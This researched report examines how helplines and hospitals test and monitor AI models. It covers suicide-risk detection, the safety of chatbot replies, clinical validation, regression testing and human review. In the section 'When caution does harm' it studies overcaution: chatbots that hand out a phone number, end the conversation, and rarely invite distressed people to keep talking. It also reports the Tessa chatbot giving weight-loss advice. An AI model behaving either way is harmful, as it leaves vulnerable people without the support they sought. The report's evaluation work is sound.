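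*Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test at krisenchat, a German text helpline for people up to the age of 25. The test used transcripts from 100 girls and women aged 14 or over, 25 at each of four risk levels. Four of the helpline's counsellors, all trained psychologists, had scored the transcripts with a standard questionnaire. The best version of the system identified the "high" level with a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 71%. With plain instructions and no worked examples, the same model found only 5% of high-risk cases. In one case, its output included a user's confirmation that she had a suicide plan, followed by the conclusion that she had expressed no current suicidal thoughts.

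The model was Mixtral-8x7B, which is now very old, so a current model would probably do better. But even the psychologists agreed less about who was at high risk (0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) than about who was at low risk (0.91). *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of 11 studies, found that chatbots matched experts fairly well at the lowest and highest levels of risk but consistently failed to tell apart the middle levels, which a helpline needs to distinguish to decide who can wait.

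A helpline can make any of these models miss fewer people by accepting more false alarms. In one study, five clinicians labelled 200 conversation segments from a working mental-health chatbot. Researchers then gave one language model five sets of instructions, each telling it to raise the alarm more readily than the last. The share of crises it missed fell from 87% to 0%, while false alarms rose. Most of the model's errors were in cases where the clinicians disagreed with each other.

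The 0% miss rate comes from fewer than 200 crisis segments, so by the formula for a test with no failures, the true rate could still be above 1.5%. The result also shows that a vendor's claim to miss nobody means little without the false alarm rate.

### Ten thousand contacts

Suppose a helpline receives 10,000 contacts, of which 100 are from people at high risk. The table applies published error rates to that helpline.

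| System | High-risk people found | Missed | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German study, as published | 62 | 38 | 2,871 | 1 in 47 |
| German study, earlier version | 44 | 56 | 1,881 | 1 in 44 |
| Classifier for SafeUT, an American crisis text service | 62 | 38 | 704 | 1 in 12 |
| Purpose-built crisis filter | 97 | 3 | 218 | 1 in 3 |

The second row uses a sensitivity of 44% and a specificity of 81% from *Large Language Models in Automated Suicide Risk Factor Monitoring*, the appendix to an earlier version of the German study. The published paper replaced those figures. The third row comes from *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk*, and the fourth from *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025). Neither of these last two systems is a general model that a helpline could use just by writing instructions.

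The rows can't be ranked against each other, because the researchers used different conversations and different definitions of risk. The false alarm figure for the German study is especially uncertain. Thomas and colleagues tested "high" against the other three levels combined, so rating a person at very high risk as "high" counted as a false alarm. The sample also had as many people at moderate and very high risk as at low risk. A helpline where most people are at low risk might get fewer false alarms than the table suggests.

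The figure of 100 in 10,000 is also an assumption. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot, and found suicidal thoughts or self-injury in 6 of them, or 1%. In *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, a study of another mental-health chatbot, 13% of users in one group and 20.5% in a group with clinical symptoms screened positive for suicide risk. If 1,000 of the 10,000 contacts were high-risk, the published German system would find 620 of them, miss 380 and raise 2,610 false alarms, so about one in five alarms would be correct. A helpline has to measure how many of its own contacts are high-risk before it can interpret a vendor's figures.

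### What the errors cost

The published German system raises 2,933 alarms, of which 62 are correct. If a counsellor needs five minutes to check each alarm, checking them all would take about 244 hours. In that time, counsellors could answer roughly 440 calls of the average length in Hangzhou.

That might still be worthwhile. For each high-risk person the system finds, counsellors make about 46 needless checks, which take just under four hours, and most people would spend four hours to reach somebody in danger. By the threshold formula, a helpline should make the checks if the benefit of finding that person outweighs the burden of the 46 needless ones. But a helpline with unanswered calls has no spare hours. While counsellors make those checks, they can't talk to other callers, some of whom will also be at high risk.

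A helpline can use the same reasoning to choose between settings. The published German system finds 18 more people than the earlier version but raises 990 more false alarms, so staff would have 55 more false alarms to check for each additional person found.

If the model only reorders the queue, nobody has to check its alarms, but its mistakes make some people wait longer. Suppose 100 people are waiting and the helpline answers everyone the German system flags first. Without the ranking, a high-risk person would be about 50th on average. With it, those the system flags move up to about 15th, and those it misses drop to about 65th. The average position for all high-risk people improves to 34th, but the 38% whom the system misses wait longer.

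False alarms push the high-risk people whom a model misses further back in the queue. The SafeUT classifier finds the same share of high-risk people but flags far fewer others, so those it misses would be about 54th in the queue instead of 65th. The helpline can also limit their wait by moving anyone who has waited a set maximum time to the front, whatever the model's score.

The best-known attempt to derive an accuracy requirement for suicide prediction from costs and benefits concerned American primary care, not helplines. In a 2021 paper in *JAMA Psychiatry*, Eric Ross and colleagues estimated that a model with a specificity of 95% would need a sensitivity of about 17% to be cost-effective if the patients it flagged received follow-up contact, and about 36% if they received a course of cognitive behavioural therapy. Because the required accuracy depends on the response, a helpline that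 can offer only a quick check has a different requirement from one that can send a crisis team, and neither can work out its requirement from the model's test results alone.

Before a helpline uses a model to rank its queue, it should run the model on people's first messages as they arrive, without acting on its rankings. The Hangzhou and German researchers gave their models finished conversations, and *Large language models in adolescent suicide prevention* warns that retrospective studies like these don't show that a model is ready to make decisions in real time. The helpline can then compare the model's ranking with what counsellors later learned, and calculate how long the people the model missed would have waited.

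### What a safe reply looks like

A model that replies to people in distress has to do much more than recognise danger. Bentley and colleagues at the mental-health company Spring Health tested three general models (GPT-4o, GPT-5 and a preview of Gemini 3, all since superseded) with VERA-MH, an evaluation with written rules for good and harmful chatbot behaviour. They generated 90 conversations between the models and simulated users. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five points, including whether the chatbot noticed possible risk, asked about it, and guided the person to human help.

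A test that measured only whether the chatbots detected signs of risk would have passed them, because clinicians said in only 4 of 270 ratings that a chatbot had failed to respond to such signs. But in 144 of the 270 ratings (53%), a clinician judged the chatbot's behaviour potentially harmful because it never asked whether the person was safe or having suicidal thoughts, which crisis counsellors learn to ask directly.

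The clinicians' ratings agreed with one another reasonably well (0.77, where 1 is perfect), and a language model acting as judge agreed with their consensus (0.81). This makes VERA-MH useful for finding faults cheaply, but less suitable for proving safety, because the four judges tested caught only 77% to 85% of the behaviour that clinicians considered potentially harmful. When two clinicians disagreed, they most often split between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", so the experts hadn't settled whether some replies were good or harmful.

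*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, 2026) compared five models on about 2,000 messages from public mental-health datasets. Each model answered every message three times, and a language model scored the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate).

| Model | Average score | Harmful replies, all messages | Harmful replies, self-harm messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 4.94 | 0.26% | At most 1.2% |
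| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.92 | 0.51% | 1.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 4.75 | 2.79% | 17.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.72 | 0.80% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 4.55 | 0.47% | 2.9% |

All five models have since been superseded, so a helpline shouldn't use the table to choose a product, though the table does show which numbers to ask for. Grok had a better average than GPT-4o mini but gave harmful replies six times as often. The overall rates look low partly because 60% of the messages involved no crisis. A vendor that tested its chatbot on ordinary conversations could report an even lower rate without making it safer for someone who self-harms.

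The models did worst with indirect messages, such as a request for information that might be innocent from one person and dangerous from another. Each model saw a single message without any earlier conversation, so indirect messages were harder to interpret than they would be in a long conversation. The scores are also approximate because GPT-4o mini, one of the models being tested, assigned them. Its scores were within one point of the human raters' scores 84% of the time, while the two human raters were within one point of each other 95% of the time.

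Small changes to a message can also stop a safeguard from working. Researchers tested ChatGPT Health with a fictional 27-year-old who described suicidal thoughts. Medical Brief reports that a banner linking to crisis services appeared every time with the original message, but in none of 16 attempts once they added normal laboratory results. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, the alerts also appeared in some lower-risk cases and failed to appear when users described specific plans. A helpline should therefore repeat its crisis tests with irrelevant details added, because real callers mention many such details.

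### When caution does harm

A vendor can make a chatbot look safer by having it give out a phone number and end the conversation. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, treated that as a possible harm. They asked 43 American clinicians and trainees to play fictional clients who disclosed risk factors, such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt, one after another over seven messages. The participants then marked what each reply contained.

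The model, OLMo-2-32b, nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the person to seek help. But only 14% of its replies invited the person to keep talking, and these invitations became rarer as the conversation went on and the person revealed more. When the seventh message disclosed past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation was 0.8%.

The study tested one open model, released in 2025 and already behind the leading models of its time. It measured the model's replies, not their effect on users. Judd and colleagues infer the harm from clinical research, which suggests that asking about suicide doesn't cause suicidal thoughts and that people who feel dismissed may stop seeking help. Some evidence is more direct. *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents*, a 2026 review, cites a study in which safety features harmed users by ending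 conversations at critical moments. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* cites another in which only 4% of replies to questions about suicide contained evidence-based prevention advice, and suggests that chatbots may have become too cautious.

False alarms can therefore hurt the caller as well as take up staff time. The two safety systems compared in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* had false crisis alarm rates of 28.4% and 48.1%. If each alarm replaced the conversation with a standard crisis message, many people who only wanted to talk would be unable to. A helpline should count these abandoned conversations as failures and set a limit on them, as it does for missed crises.

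### Evidence from live conversations

The audit of Ash in *Beyond Simulations* comes closer to what a helpline needs, because it covers 20,000 real conversations. A separate safety classifier screened for suicidal thoughts and self-injury, and clinicians confirmed that it had missed 80 conversations. *Beyond Simulations* reports that the chatbot had still given the person crisis resources in 77 of them. Testing only the classifier or only the chatbot would have given a misleading picture of the service.

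The count of three failures in 20,000 conversations may be too low, because clinicians read only the conversations that a language model had picked out and the random sample of 600. All six people in that sample who mentioned suicidal thoughts or self-injury received crisis resources, but with so few cases, the true failure rate for such people could still be as high as 39%. Displaying a phone number also doesn't mean that anybody called it.

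A strict cutoff is very hard to test because crises are rare. Showing that a model fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 high-risk conversations would take 3,000 of those conversations without a failure. If 1% of a helpline's contacts are high-risk, it would need 300,000 contacts, which would take 30 years for a service that gets 10,000 a year. Helplines would have to pool their cases or rely partly on simulated callers, who are easier to understand than real ones.

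### The eating disorder chatbot

In March 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, announced that it would close its helpline, shortly after the staff voted to unionise. It planned to keep offering other resources, including Tessa, a chatbot that university researchers had designed to deliver pre-written lessons. In a randomised trial, Tessa had reduced women's concerns about their weight and shape.

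In late May, users reported that Tessa was giving them advice on losing weight, which can make an eating disorder worse. NEDA took it offline within days. The company that ran Tessa had added generative AI to it since the trial. NEDA said it hadn't approved the change, and the company said its contract allowed it.

NEDA had better evidence than most deployers, but that evidence was for a different product. The trial had also compared Tessa with no immediate help. That was a sensible test for a chatbot that teaches lessons to people who would otherwise get none, but it couldn't show what would happen to people who could previously talk to a trained person and now had only Tessa.

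### Compared with an unanswered call

Still, the argument for letting a model reply is strongest for the many people who contact a helpline and don't reach anyone. *Automating multi-label crisis detection in psychological support hotlines with pre-trained models* reports that demand for mental-health services has outgrown the supply of trained staff. The 988 Lifeline answers roughly 90% of its calls. If a helpline answered the same share of 10,000 contacts, 1,000 would go unanswered, and about 10 of those would be from people at high risk, assuming their contacts are as likely to be answered as anyone else's.

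Some of these people already turn to AI. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) studied people who had used general chatbots during a mental-health crisis, often because they couldn't get professional help or were afraid of burdening others. For someone who would otherwise use a consumer chatbot, a helpline's own tested version could be an improvement, particularly if it can bring in a counsellor.

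But a caller who gets no answer may still reach a human by staying on hold for five more minutes, trying again in the morning or accepting a call back. A chatbot that seems good enough could lead that person to stop trying. The helpline therefore has to find out how many people eventually reach a human, with and without the chatbot.

A helpline could test a chatbot in a randomised trial among people whom no counsellor can answer in time. Everyone would keep their place in the queue and be offered a call back, and half would also get the chatbot. Suppose half of these people normally reach a counsellor within a day. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60%, the helpline would need about 390 people in each group. Suicides are too rare for a trial of that size to show an effect on them, but it could show whether the chatbot leads people towards human help or away from it. A counsellor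 would have to watch the conversations and be able to step in, which would limit how many people could take part at once.

The result would apply only to people who would otherwise have had no answer. If the helpline later cut its counsellors' hours because the chatbot was handling calls adequately, more callers would get the chatbot instead of a person. The helpline would then have to show that the chatbot did about as well as the counsellors, and none of the studies here has tested that with real callers.

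## How far does the comparison with clinical validation hold?

A helpline that runs a randomised trial of a chatbot is borrowing a method from medicine, where a drug has to pass a series of tests before doctors can prescribe it. *Developing a Framework for Self-regulatory Governance in Healthcare AI Research* describes four phases: phase I tests safety, phase II looks for benefits and side effects, phase III is a large trial, and phase IV watches for problems after approval. *Clinical trials informed framework for real world clinical implementation and deployment* (Hernandez-Boussard, Landman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that hospitals introduce AI in similar phases, testing first for safety, then for efficacy, and then against existing practice.

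| Stage | Question for a drug or device | Counterpart for a general model |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test | Does it work in cells, in animals or on a test bench? | Does it answer a fixed set of test cases correctly? |
| Silent trial | Does a new diagnostic device agree with the current one on the same patients? | Would its output have been right on the deployer's live cases? |
| Supervised pilot | Can a small, closely watched group take it safely, and at what dose? | Can a small group of staff work with it safely, and what errors do they meet? |
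| Randomised trial | Do patients do better than with the usual treatment? | Do patients, callers or staff do better than without it? |
| Surveillance after approval | Do rare harms appear in wider use? | Do rare harms appear, and has the product or its use changed? |

The silent trial has no equivalent for drugs, because nobody can give a patient a drug and stop it from having an effect.

A product can pass one stage and fail the next. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* describes a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched specialists on stored images but failed in clinics in Thailand. Poor lighting and slow internet made it reject images or time out. A silent trial in those clinics could have revealed the problem, which a laboratory test of accuracy could not detect. Only a comparison with ordinary practice, ideally a randomised one, can show whether a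 product helps people, and few deployers carry one out.

### Duke's trial measured work

Duke's trial of Scout, its record-search assistant, measured how well clinicians worked, not what happened to patients. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues explain that senior physicians wrote realistic tasks, such as preparing a cancer case for a meeting of specialists, and chose ten patients' records for each. Each of the 20 participants did five cases with Scout and five without. This crossover design compares each participant's work with and without Scout, so a few unusually fast workers can't distort the result. Scout saved less than four minutes per case on average.

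The physicians who had written the tasks then scored the work blind, from 0 to 10. Duke set a noninferiority margin of 0.5 points on the average score, which was meant to keep the typical piece of work from dropping a category. On the accuracy scale, for example, an 8 meant no clinically significant errors and a 7 meant an error of moderate importance. The results ruled out a loss of more than 0.33 points on accuracy, completeness or relevance.

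That margin limits only the average, however. One piece of work in 15 could have scored five points lower with Scout, and the average would have fallen by just 0.33. Participants rated their own performance slightly lower with Scout, although the physicians' scores didn't fall, so a hospital that relied on a staff survey might have drawn the wrong conclusion.

### Stanford's pilot had no comparison group

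Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* describes a supervised pilot on a 24-bed unit. For ten weeks from August 2025, a tool called MedAgentBrief emailed 11 doctors a draft summary of each patient's stay every morning. The doctors could ignore the drafts, but they used the AI's text for 57% of the 384 discharges.

They also gave feedback on 100 summaries. Of these, 25 left something out, 20 contained inaccuracies and 2 contained hallucinations. The doctors thought 88 could do no harm even if nobody edited them, and one could do moderate harm. That summary reported a switch from intravenous antibiotics to tablets. It left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course, and that the tablets were to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. Independent reviewers later decided that the omission posed no risk.

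These figures may be too favourable. Doctors gave feedback on 40% of the summaries they used but only 7% of those they didn't, so many of the worst drafts could be missing from the results. The doctors' burnout scores fell during the pilot, but without a comparison group we can't tell whether the tool was the reason. The doctors believed they were saving more than ten minutes per summary, but the record system's logs showed a saving of at most three minutes.

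The tool stayed in routine use for six more months. Stanford turned it off in April 2026, ahead of the launch of a similar product from its records supplier. The published evidence covers a tool the hospital no longer uses, and the replacement needs its own evidence.

### The Kenyan trial measured patients' health

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma see patients on their own. Its AI Consult tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check notes as an officer types them, and shows a green, yellow or red signal. In earlier versions, officers had to ask for advice and seldom did, according to Thitu (2025) in *How Penda Health Leverages AI to Enhance Clinical Safety*.

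*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), the first large study, reports that officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. But patients can recover despite an error or stay ill after error-free care, so the next step was to measure patient outcomes.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at 16 clinics that randomly assigned 52 officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients and phoned them 3 and 14 days after their visit. They counted a treatment failure if a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency or more specialised care, or suffered a harm such as a missed diagnosis.

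Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. These rates are hard to compare because the two groups of officers saw different numbers of patients at each clinic. At one clinic, officers with the tool saw 329 of the trial's patients and those without it saw 24. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the tool led to 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more. The trial found no clear benefit, and a very large one is unlikely.

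Other results were better. Independent physicians rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans more highly when officers had the tool. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, while running the model cost 4 cents. Both Kenyan studies found better clinical work, but the trial couldn't confirm that patients' health improved as a result. A deployer that has measured only errors should be careful about promising better health.

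Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe in their summary, and the study's reviewers linked none of the 33 hospitalisations and deaths to the tool. Later in the paper, Agweyu and colleagues more cautiously note that they had set no noninferiority margin for harm, and that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. Physicians also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with a red signal and judged 42 of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

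Two weeks may also be too short to see some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who says AI Consult helped her catch an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. If she had sent the child home and he had seemed well for two weeks, a trial like this one would probably have recorded a success.

### Where the comparison fails

Regulators approve a drug for particular conditions and doses, but a general chat tool has no list of approved uses. In the talk *Trust but verify*, Keyes (2025), a data scientist at Stanford Health Care, says it is impossible to test a language model on every task an organisation might give it. Doctors also prescribe drugs for conditions outside the approval, but a prescription leaves a record. By contrast, Veterans Affairs couldn't tell how much of its staff's use of chat tools was clinical.

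A drug also comes in a few fixed strengths, whereas people can type anything into a chatbot. A test covers a sample of possible inputs, and its results may be a poor guide to how the model handles an input unlike any of those tested. Small differences in wording can change the answer, so a trial result depends partly on who typed the inputs. For example, Penda's trained officers would probably describe a patient differently from how the patient's mother would.

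The largest difference is that the AI product changes. A manufacturer can't replace the active ingredient in a pill and keep citing the old trial. But the eating disorder chatbot Tessa gained generative AI after its trial, and GOV.UK Chat moved from one company's model to another's. Agweyu and colleagues call their result a "temporal benchmark" because newer models had appeared by the time they published it.

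### Making a model more like a device

Defenders of clinical validation have an answer to each of these points. A general model has no single use to validate, but a deployer can approve each use separately. *From task-specific AI to multimodal foundation models in PET/CT* recommends this for models that read medical scans. The deployer defines a narrow use, collects evidence for that use, and moves from testing on stored cases to a silent trial and then to assisted use.

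Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, object that tasks multiply too quickly for a hospital to monitor each one. They propose grouping tasks by shared capability, such as summarising. In their hypothetical example, a hospital uses one model to write discharge summaries, consultation notes and instructions to patients. All three types of document occasionally omit something, but too rarely for anyone to see a pattern. When the hospital combines the reports, it finds that the omissions occur when the input is very long, and it fixes the problem for all three tasks at once. This is a good way to find shared faults, but a model that summarises well for doctors could still confuse patients. Kellogg and colleagues accept that the riskiest uses need separate monitoring.

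A deployer can also restrict inputs. Penda's officers never had to write a question, because the system sent their notes to the model with fixed instructions and required the answer in a fixed format. This reduced the effect of wording but did not remove it, since the notes still contained free text. GOV.UK Chat uses filters to restrict inputs from the public. Such restrictions may prevent a doctor from asking an unusual question.

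Finally, a deployer can keep using one version of the model, as the Kenyan trial did, but only while the vendor keeps that version running. Keyes says Stanford was using older models that would lose support within a couple of months. The Kenyan researchers enrolled their first patient in April 2025 and published in mid-2026, so a hospital that waited for such a trial might find that the vendor no longer offers the tested version.

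The comparison holds fairly well for a product with one use, fixed instructions and a fixed version. It is weakest for open-ended chat with a model that the vendor updates at will.

### Which changes need a new test?

*Monitor for value*, a hospital playbook from the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe), treats a retrained model as a new clinical tool that needs as much validation as the original. A hospital that repeated its whole approval process after every vendor update might never finish. *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)*, which concerns research ethics, is less strict and asks reviewers to look at any material change and decide whether the system needs approval again.

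The right test depends on what changed.

| Change | Example | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The vendor replaces the underlying model | All saved test cases, some new ones, resistance to misuse, and the cutoff for any alerts |
| Instructions | The hospital asks for shorter notes | All saved test cases, with particular attention to omissions |
| Data sources | A search covers two years of records instead of all of them | Cases whose answer depends on the source that changed |
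| User group | A tool for doctors opens to patients | A new pilot with those users |
| Purpose | A summarising tool starts to suggest diagnoses | Everything, including whether the product is now a medical device |

Deployers are likely to overlook changes that they make themselves, such as Duke's two-year limit on Scout's searches, because the model stays the same.

### Using a fixed regression set

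A regression set is a collection of cases with agreed answers that a deployer reruns after each change. Keyes's example is a tool that recommends whether a patient should see a specialist. Clinicians read the notes of a hundred patients and decide whether they would refer each one. The hospital can then compare any new model's recommendations with the clinicians' decisions. The cases stay inside the hospital, so no developer can have trained a model on them.

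Running the old and new versions on the same cases makes differences easier to detect. Suppose the old version gets 180 of 200 cases right (90%) and the new one gets 171 (85.5%). If these scores came from two separate sets of cases, chance could easily explain the gap. But the deployer can look at just the cases where the result changed. Say the new version fails 12 cases that the old one passed, and passes 3 that the old one failed. If the two versions were equally good, each changed case would be like a coin toss. The chance of 12 or more new failures among 15 changes would be

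(455 + 105 + 15 + 1) / 2¹⁵ = 1.8%.

The numbers in brackets are the ways to get 12, 13, 14 or 15 new failures. The new version is therefore probably worse.

An unchanged total can also hide a problem. With 12 new failures and 12 new passes, the score would stay at 180, but staff who had learned to watch for the old mistakes would face different ones, so someone should read every new failure. Running the old version twice also helps show how much of the change may be chance, because a language model can give different answers to the same case.

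For summaries, the agreed answer can be a list of facts. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), clinicians choose the key facts that a summary must contain, and several language models vote on whether each is there, which catches omissions. Automatic marking still needs supervision. In Duke's check of Scout, the LLM judge flagged 17 claims as unsupported and was wrong about 11.

A regression set gradually loses its value. If a team keeps rewriting the instructions until all 200 cases pass, the result mainly shows that the instructions fit those cases, so the team should keep some back for the final check. The set also contains questions from earlier users, so it can't show whether a tool for doctors is ready for patients. Duke plans to have clinicians review each new use and add the reviewed cases to the set.

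### Agreeing on changes in advance

For medical devices, the FDA has a formal procedure called a predetermined change control plan. *Evaluation and Monitoring* (2026), a governance handbook for academic medical centres, explains that the plan sets out the intended changes, what triggers retraining and the lowest acceptable performance. The FDA has to approve the plan before the maker carries out those changes.

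An AI scribe that isn't a device has no such plan unless the hospital negotiates one. It could contain terms like these, with invented figures:

- The vendor gives 60 days' notice of a new model and keeps the old one available for 60 days after the switch.
- The hospital runs both versions on its 200 saved cases.
- The new version goes live only if it makes no new errors about drugs or allergies and has at most five more new failures than new passes.
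- A named doctor signs the decision and can order a return to the old version.
- A new purpose or user group needs full approval.

*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* likewise recommends that hospitals set validation criteria in advance, document each approval and keep the ability to return to the previous version. But a plan can't cover unannounced changes, and Kellogg and colleagues warn that deployers may not know when a vendor has updated a model. To detect such updates, a hospital could run 20 of its saved cases every week and investigate if the answers suddenly change.

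### Monitoring and stop rules

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes Stanford Health Care's approach to systems already in use. It divides monitoring into three questions: whether the system is running properly, whether its output is still accurate, and whether it still benefits clinicians and patients. Each monitoring plan specifies what to measure, when to review it, who has to act and what that person should do.

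Keyes's talk shows how this works. For the specialist referrals, Stanford tracks how often clinicians disagree with the model, and the data team investigates when the rate rises. A falling rate is harder to interpret, because the model may have improved or the clinicians may have stopped checking. In August 2025, an automatic report showed that GPT-4o mini was hallucinating much more often than two other models in use, and the team recommended dropping it.

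Published advice on when to stop using a model is mostly about procedure. DiMe recommends making a named person responsible for each model, pausing and recalibrating a model that fails, and retiring it if that doesn't work. *Public Health Responsible AI Capability (PH-RAIC) Framework* recommends that agencies decide in advance what would trigger retraining or suspension, but neither it nor DiMe suggests a numerical threshold.

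*IMPACC Monitoring* describes how the University of California, San Francisco chose measures for its AI scribe. A panel rated each possible measure from 1 to 9 and kept those that scored at least 7 for importance and 5 for feasibility. This method produces measures that staff can collect, but it would drop one that everyone considered vital if it was too hard to collect. A measure of what the scribe leaves out of its notes could well be dropped for this reason, because finding omissions means comparing notes with recordings.

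A hospital can work out its own simple rule for when to pause an AI scribe. Suppose it approved the scribe on the basis that 10% of notes contain an error that needs correcting, and two doctors check 50 random notes a month. They should find about 5 such notes. If the hospital pauses the scribe whenever they find 10 or more, it will do so needlessly in about 2.5% of months, or once every three and a half years. If the true rate doubles to 20%, the hospital has a 56% chance of catching the increase each month, so it will usually do so within two months.

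Monthly sampling doesn't work for rare errors. An AI scribe could record the wrong drug in 1 note in 1,000 for years without any of those notes appearing in the sample. A single confirmed error of this kind should start an investigation, which requires staff to report it and a system that can record that AI was involved. The Veterans Affairs system had no category for AI involvement.

The Kenyan trial had clearer safety oversight than most live services do. The researchers had to report every serious event to an independent safety board within 48 hours of learning about it. The board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial. A hospital could give a similar role to a few clinicians who had no part in buying the product.

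Many hospitals fall well short of this. In interviews for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, most institutions described informal methods. One senior informatics doctor recalled that nobody had monitored anything five years earlier, so the team began with yearly checks. For organisations that can't monitor a system properly, *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) suggests a "sunset" clause, under which approval soon expires and the system has to pass its tests again. It also recommends a plan for removing the system safely, including if the vendor goes out of business.

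### Should local tests replace outside ones?

Medical researchers traditionally trust a predictive model more once it has passed external validation, a test on patients from somewhere other than where it was developed. In *All models are local*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue that hospitals should stop treating external validation as final proof, and that each hospital should instead test a model on its own patients before use and at regular intervals afterwards.

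They argue that an external test describes one place at one time, often a place researchers chose because its data were available. They also argue that some models shouldn't work equally well everywhere. A model that predicts which patients will return to hospital relies partly on how each hospital delivers care, so if it were equally accurate in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they would ask why. A good accuracy score also doesn't show that the model improves anyone's decisions.

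Some research on clinical validation concerns models that a hospital can retrain on its own data, which it usually can't do with a licensed general model. Such models are usually expected to get worse as patients become less like those in the training data. Kellogg and colleagues argue that this doesn't apply in the same way to a general model, which never had a defined patient population. But a general model's behaviour can still vary between populations in ways that are hard to predict, and the vendor can replace the model, so the case for repeated tests is at least as strong.

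The case for dropping outside tests is weaker. The problems with Epic's first sepsis model became widely known only through an independent study. A hospital testing a product it has bought has a reason to want it to pass, and may have too few patients to detect a failure. Outside tests can expose a bad product to everyone, and local tests are useful for checking whether a good one works in a particular place.

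Repeated testing is also slow and expensive for small hospitals, because they need to check as many cases as large ones do. Stanford's 24-bed unit discharged about 37 patients a week. At that rate, collecting 200 summaries would take more than five weeks, and the 3,000 needed to rule out an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would take about a year and a half. The vendor might well have replaced the model by then. The hospital also has to pay for every round of checking, and Keyes warns that clinicians' time costs more than most people would guess. Stanford keeps the cost down by building feedback into its doctors' normal work, but it also has data scientists to analyse the results.

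IHI says most health systems don't yet have the staff or money for comprehensive monitoring. *A roadmap to fair and trustworthy prediction model validation in healthcare* (2023) allows researchers who lack local data to consider data from a similar population, but still calls for a formal test on the patients who will be affected. Youssef and colleagues doubt that anyone can judge similarity well enough, since two hospitals with similar patients may work differently. Kellogg and colleagues propose a "lite" version for small organisations, with basic safety checks and a simple sample of summaries for staff to read.

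Small hospitals could also share the work. A group of them could maintain one regression set and pay for one careful test of each new version. If the version failed, none of them would install it. If it passed, each hospital would still check a few dozen of its own cases, enough to notice a large drop in accuracy caused by its own records or equipment. A hospital that can't do even that could set its approval to expire after a year, so that someone has to look at the evidence before renewing it.

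## Does human review make up for a model's errors?

Many deployers approve a model that they know makes mistakes, because a professional will check its output. Stanford's training video tells staff to verify what ChatEHR tells them, and NHS England expects clinicians to approve every note that an AI scribe drafts. How much protection this gives depends on how many errors the reviewers miss:

errors left = errors made × share that reviewers miss.

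ChatEHR's summaries contained an average of 0.73 hallucinations each after launch. Stanford didn't report what share of these doctors catch. If doctors caught 80%, 0.73 × 0.2 = 0.146 would remain per summary, or about one hallucination for every seven summaries. Any new mistakes that reviewers make while editing would add to that total.

### How much do reviewers catch?

Few studies have directly measured how often reviewers catch a model's errors. In one that did, *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians, all co-authors, compared medical summaries written by Llama 3.3 70B with the source documents, marked important facts that were missing, and edited the text. Working without help, they removed or rewrote 47% of the hallucinated sentences and noticed 50% of the omissions. One clinician noticed only 20% of the omissions, while the others noticed 63% and 70%. The three spent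 about 11 minutes on each summary, more than most doctors could spare.

These figures are rough because the list of errors came from GPT-5. Only 15% of the sentences that the unaided clinicians marked as missing were on that list, so some of the "missed" omissions may reflect disagreements about what matters. Still, both results are far below 80%.

Staff also don't check everything. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues surveyed 126 staff at a Romanian hospital for *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (2026). The 56 who used general models, mostly ChatGPT, for paperwork every week said they checked an average of 70% of the output line by line. People may overstate how carefully they check, so the true share could be lower. Those who trusted the output more checked less of it. Of the 56, 36 had come across an error that could have affected a patient.

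The table applies these figures to the roughly 7,100 summaries that ChatEHR produced in its first twelve weeks.

| Assumption | Hallucinations caught | Left per summary | Left in 7,100 summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks | 0% | 0.73 | About 5,200 |
| Staff check every summary and catch 80% | 80% | 0.15 | About 1,000 |
| Staff check 70% of summaries and catch 80% in those | 56% | 0.32 | About 2,300 |
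| Staff do as well as the clinicians in Bedi and colleagues' study | 47% | 0.39 | About 2,700 |

### Doctors who get wrong advice

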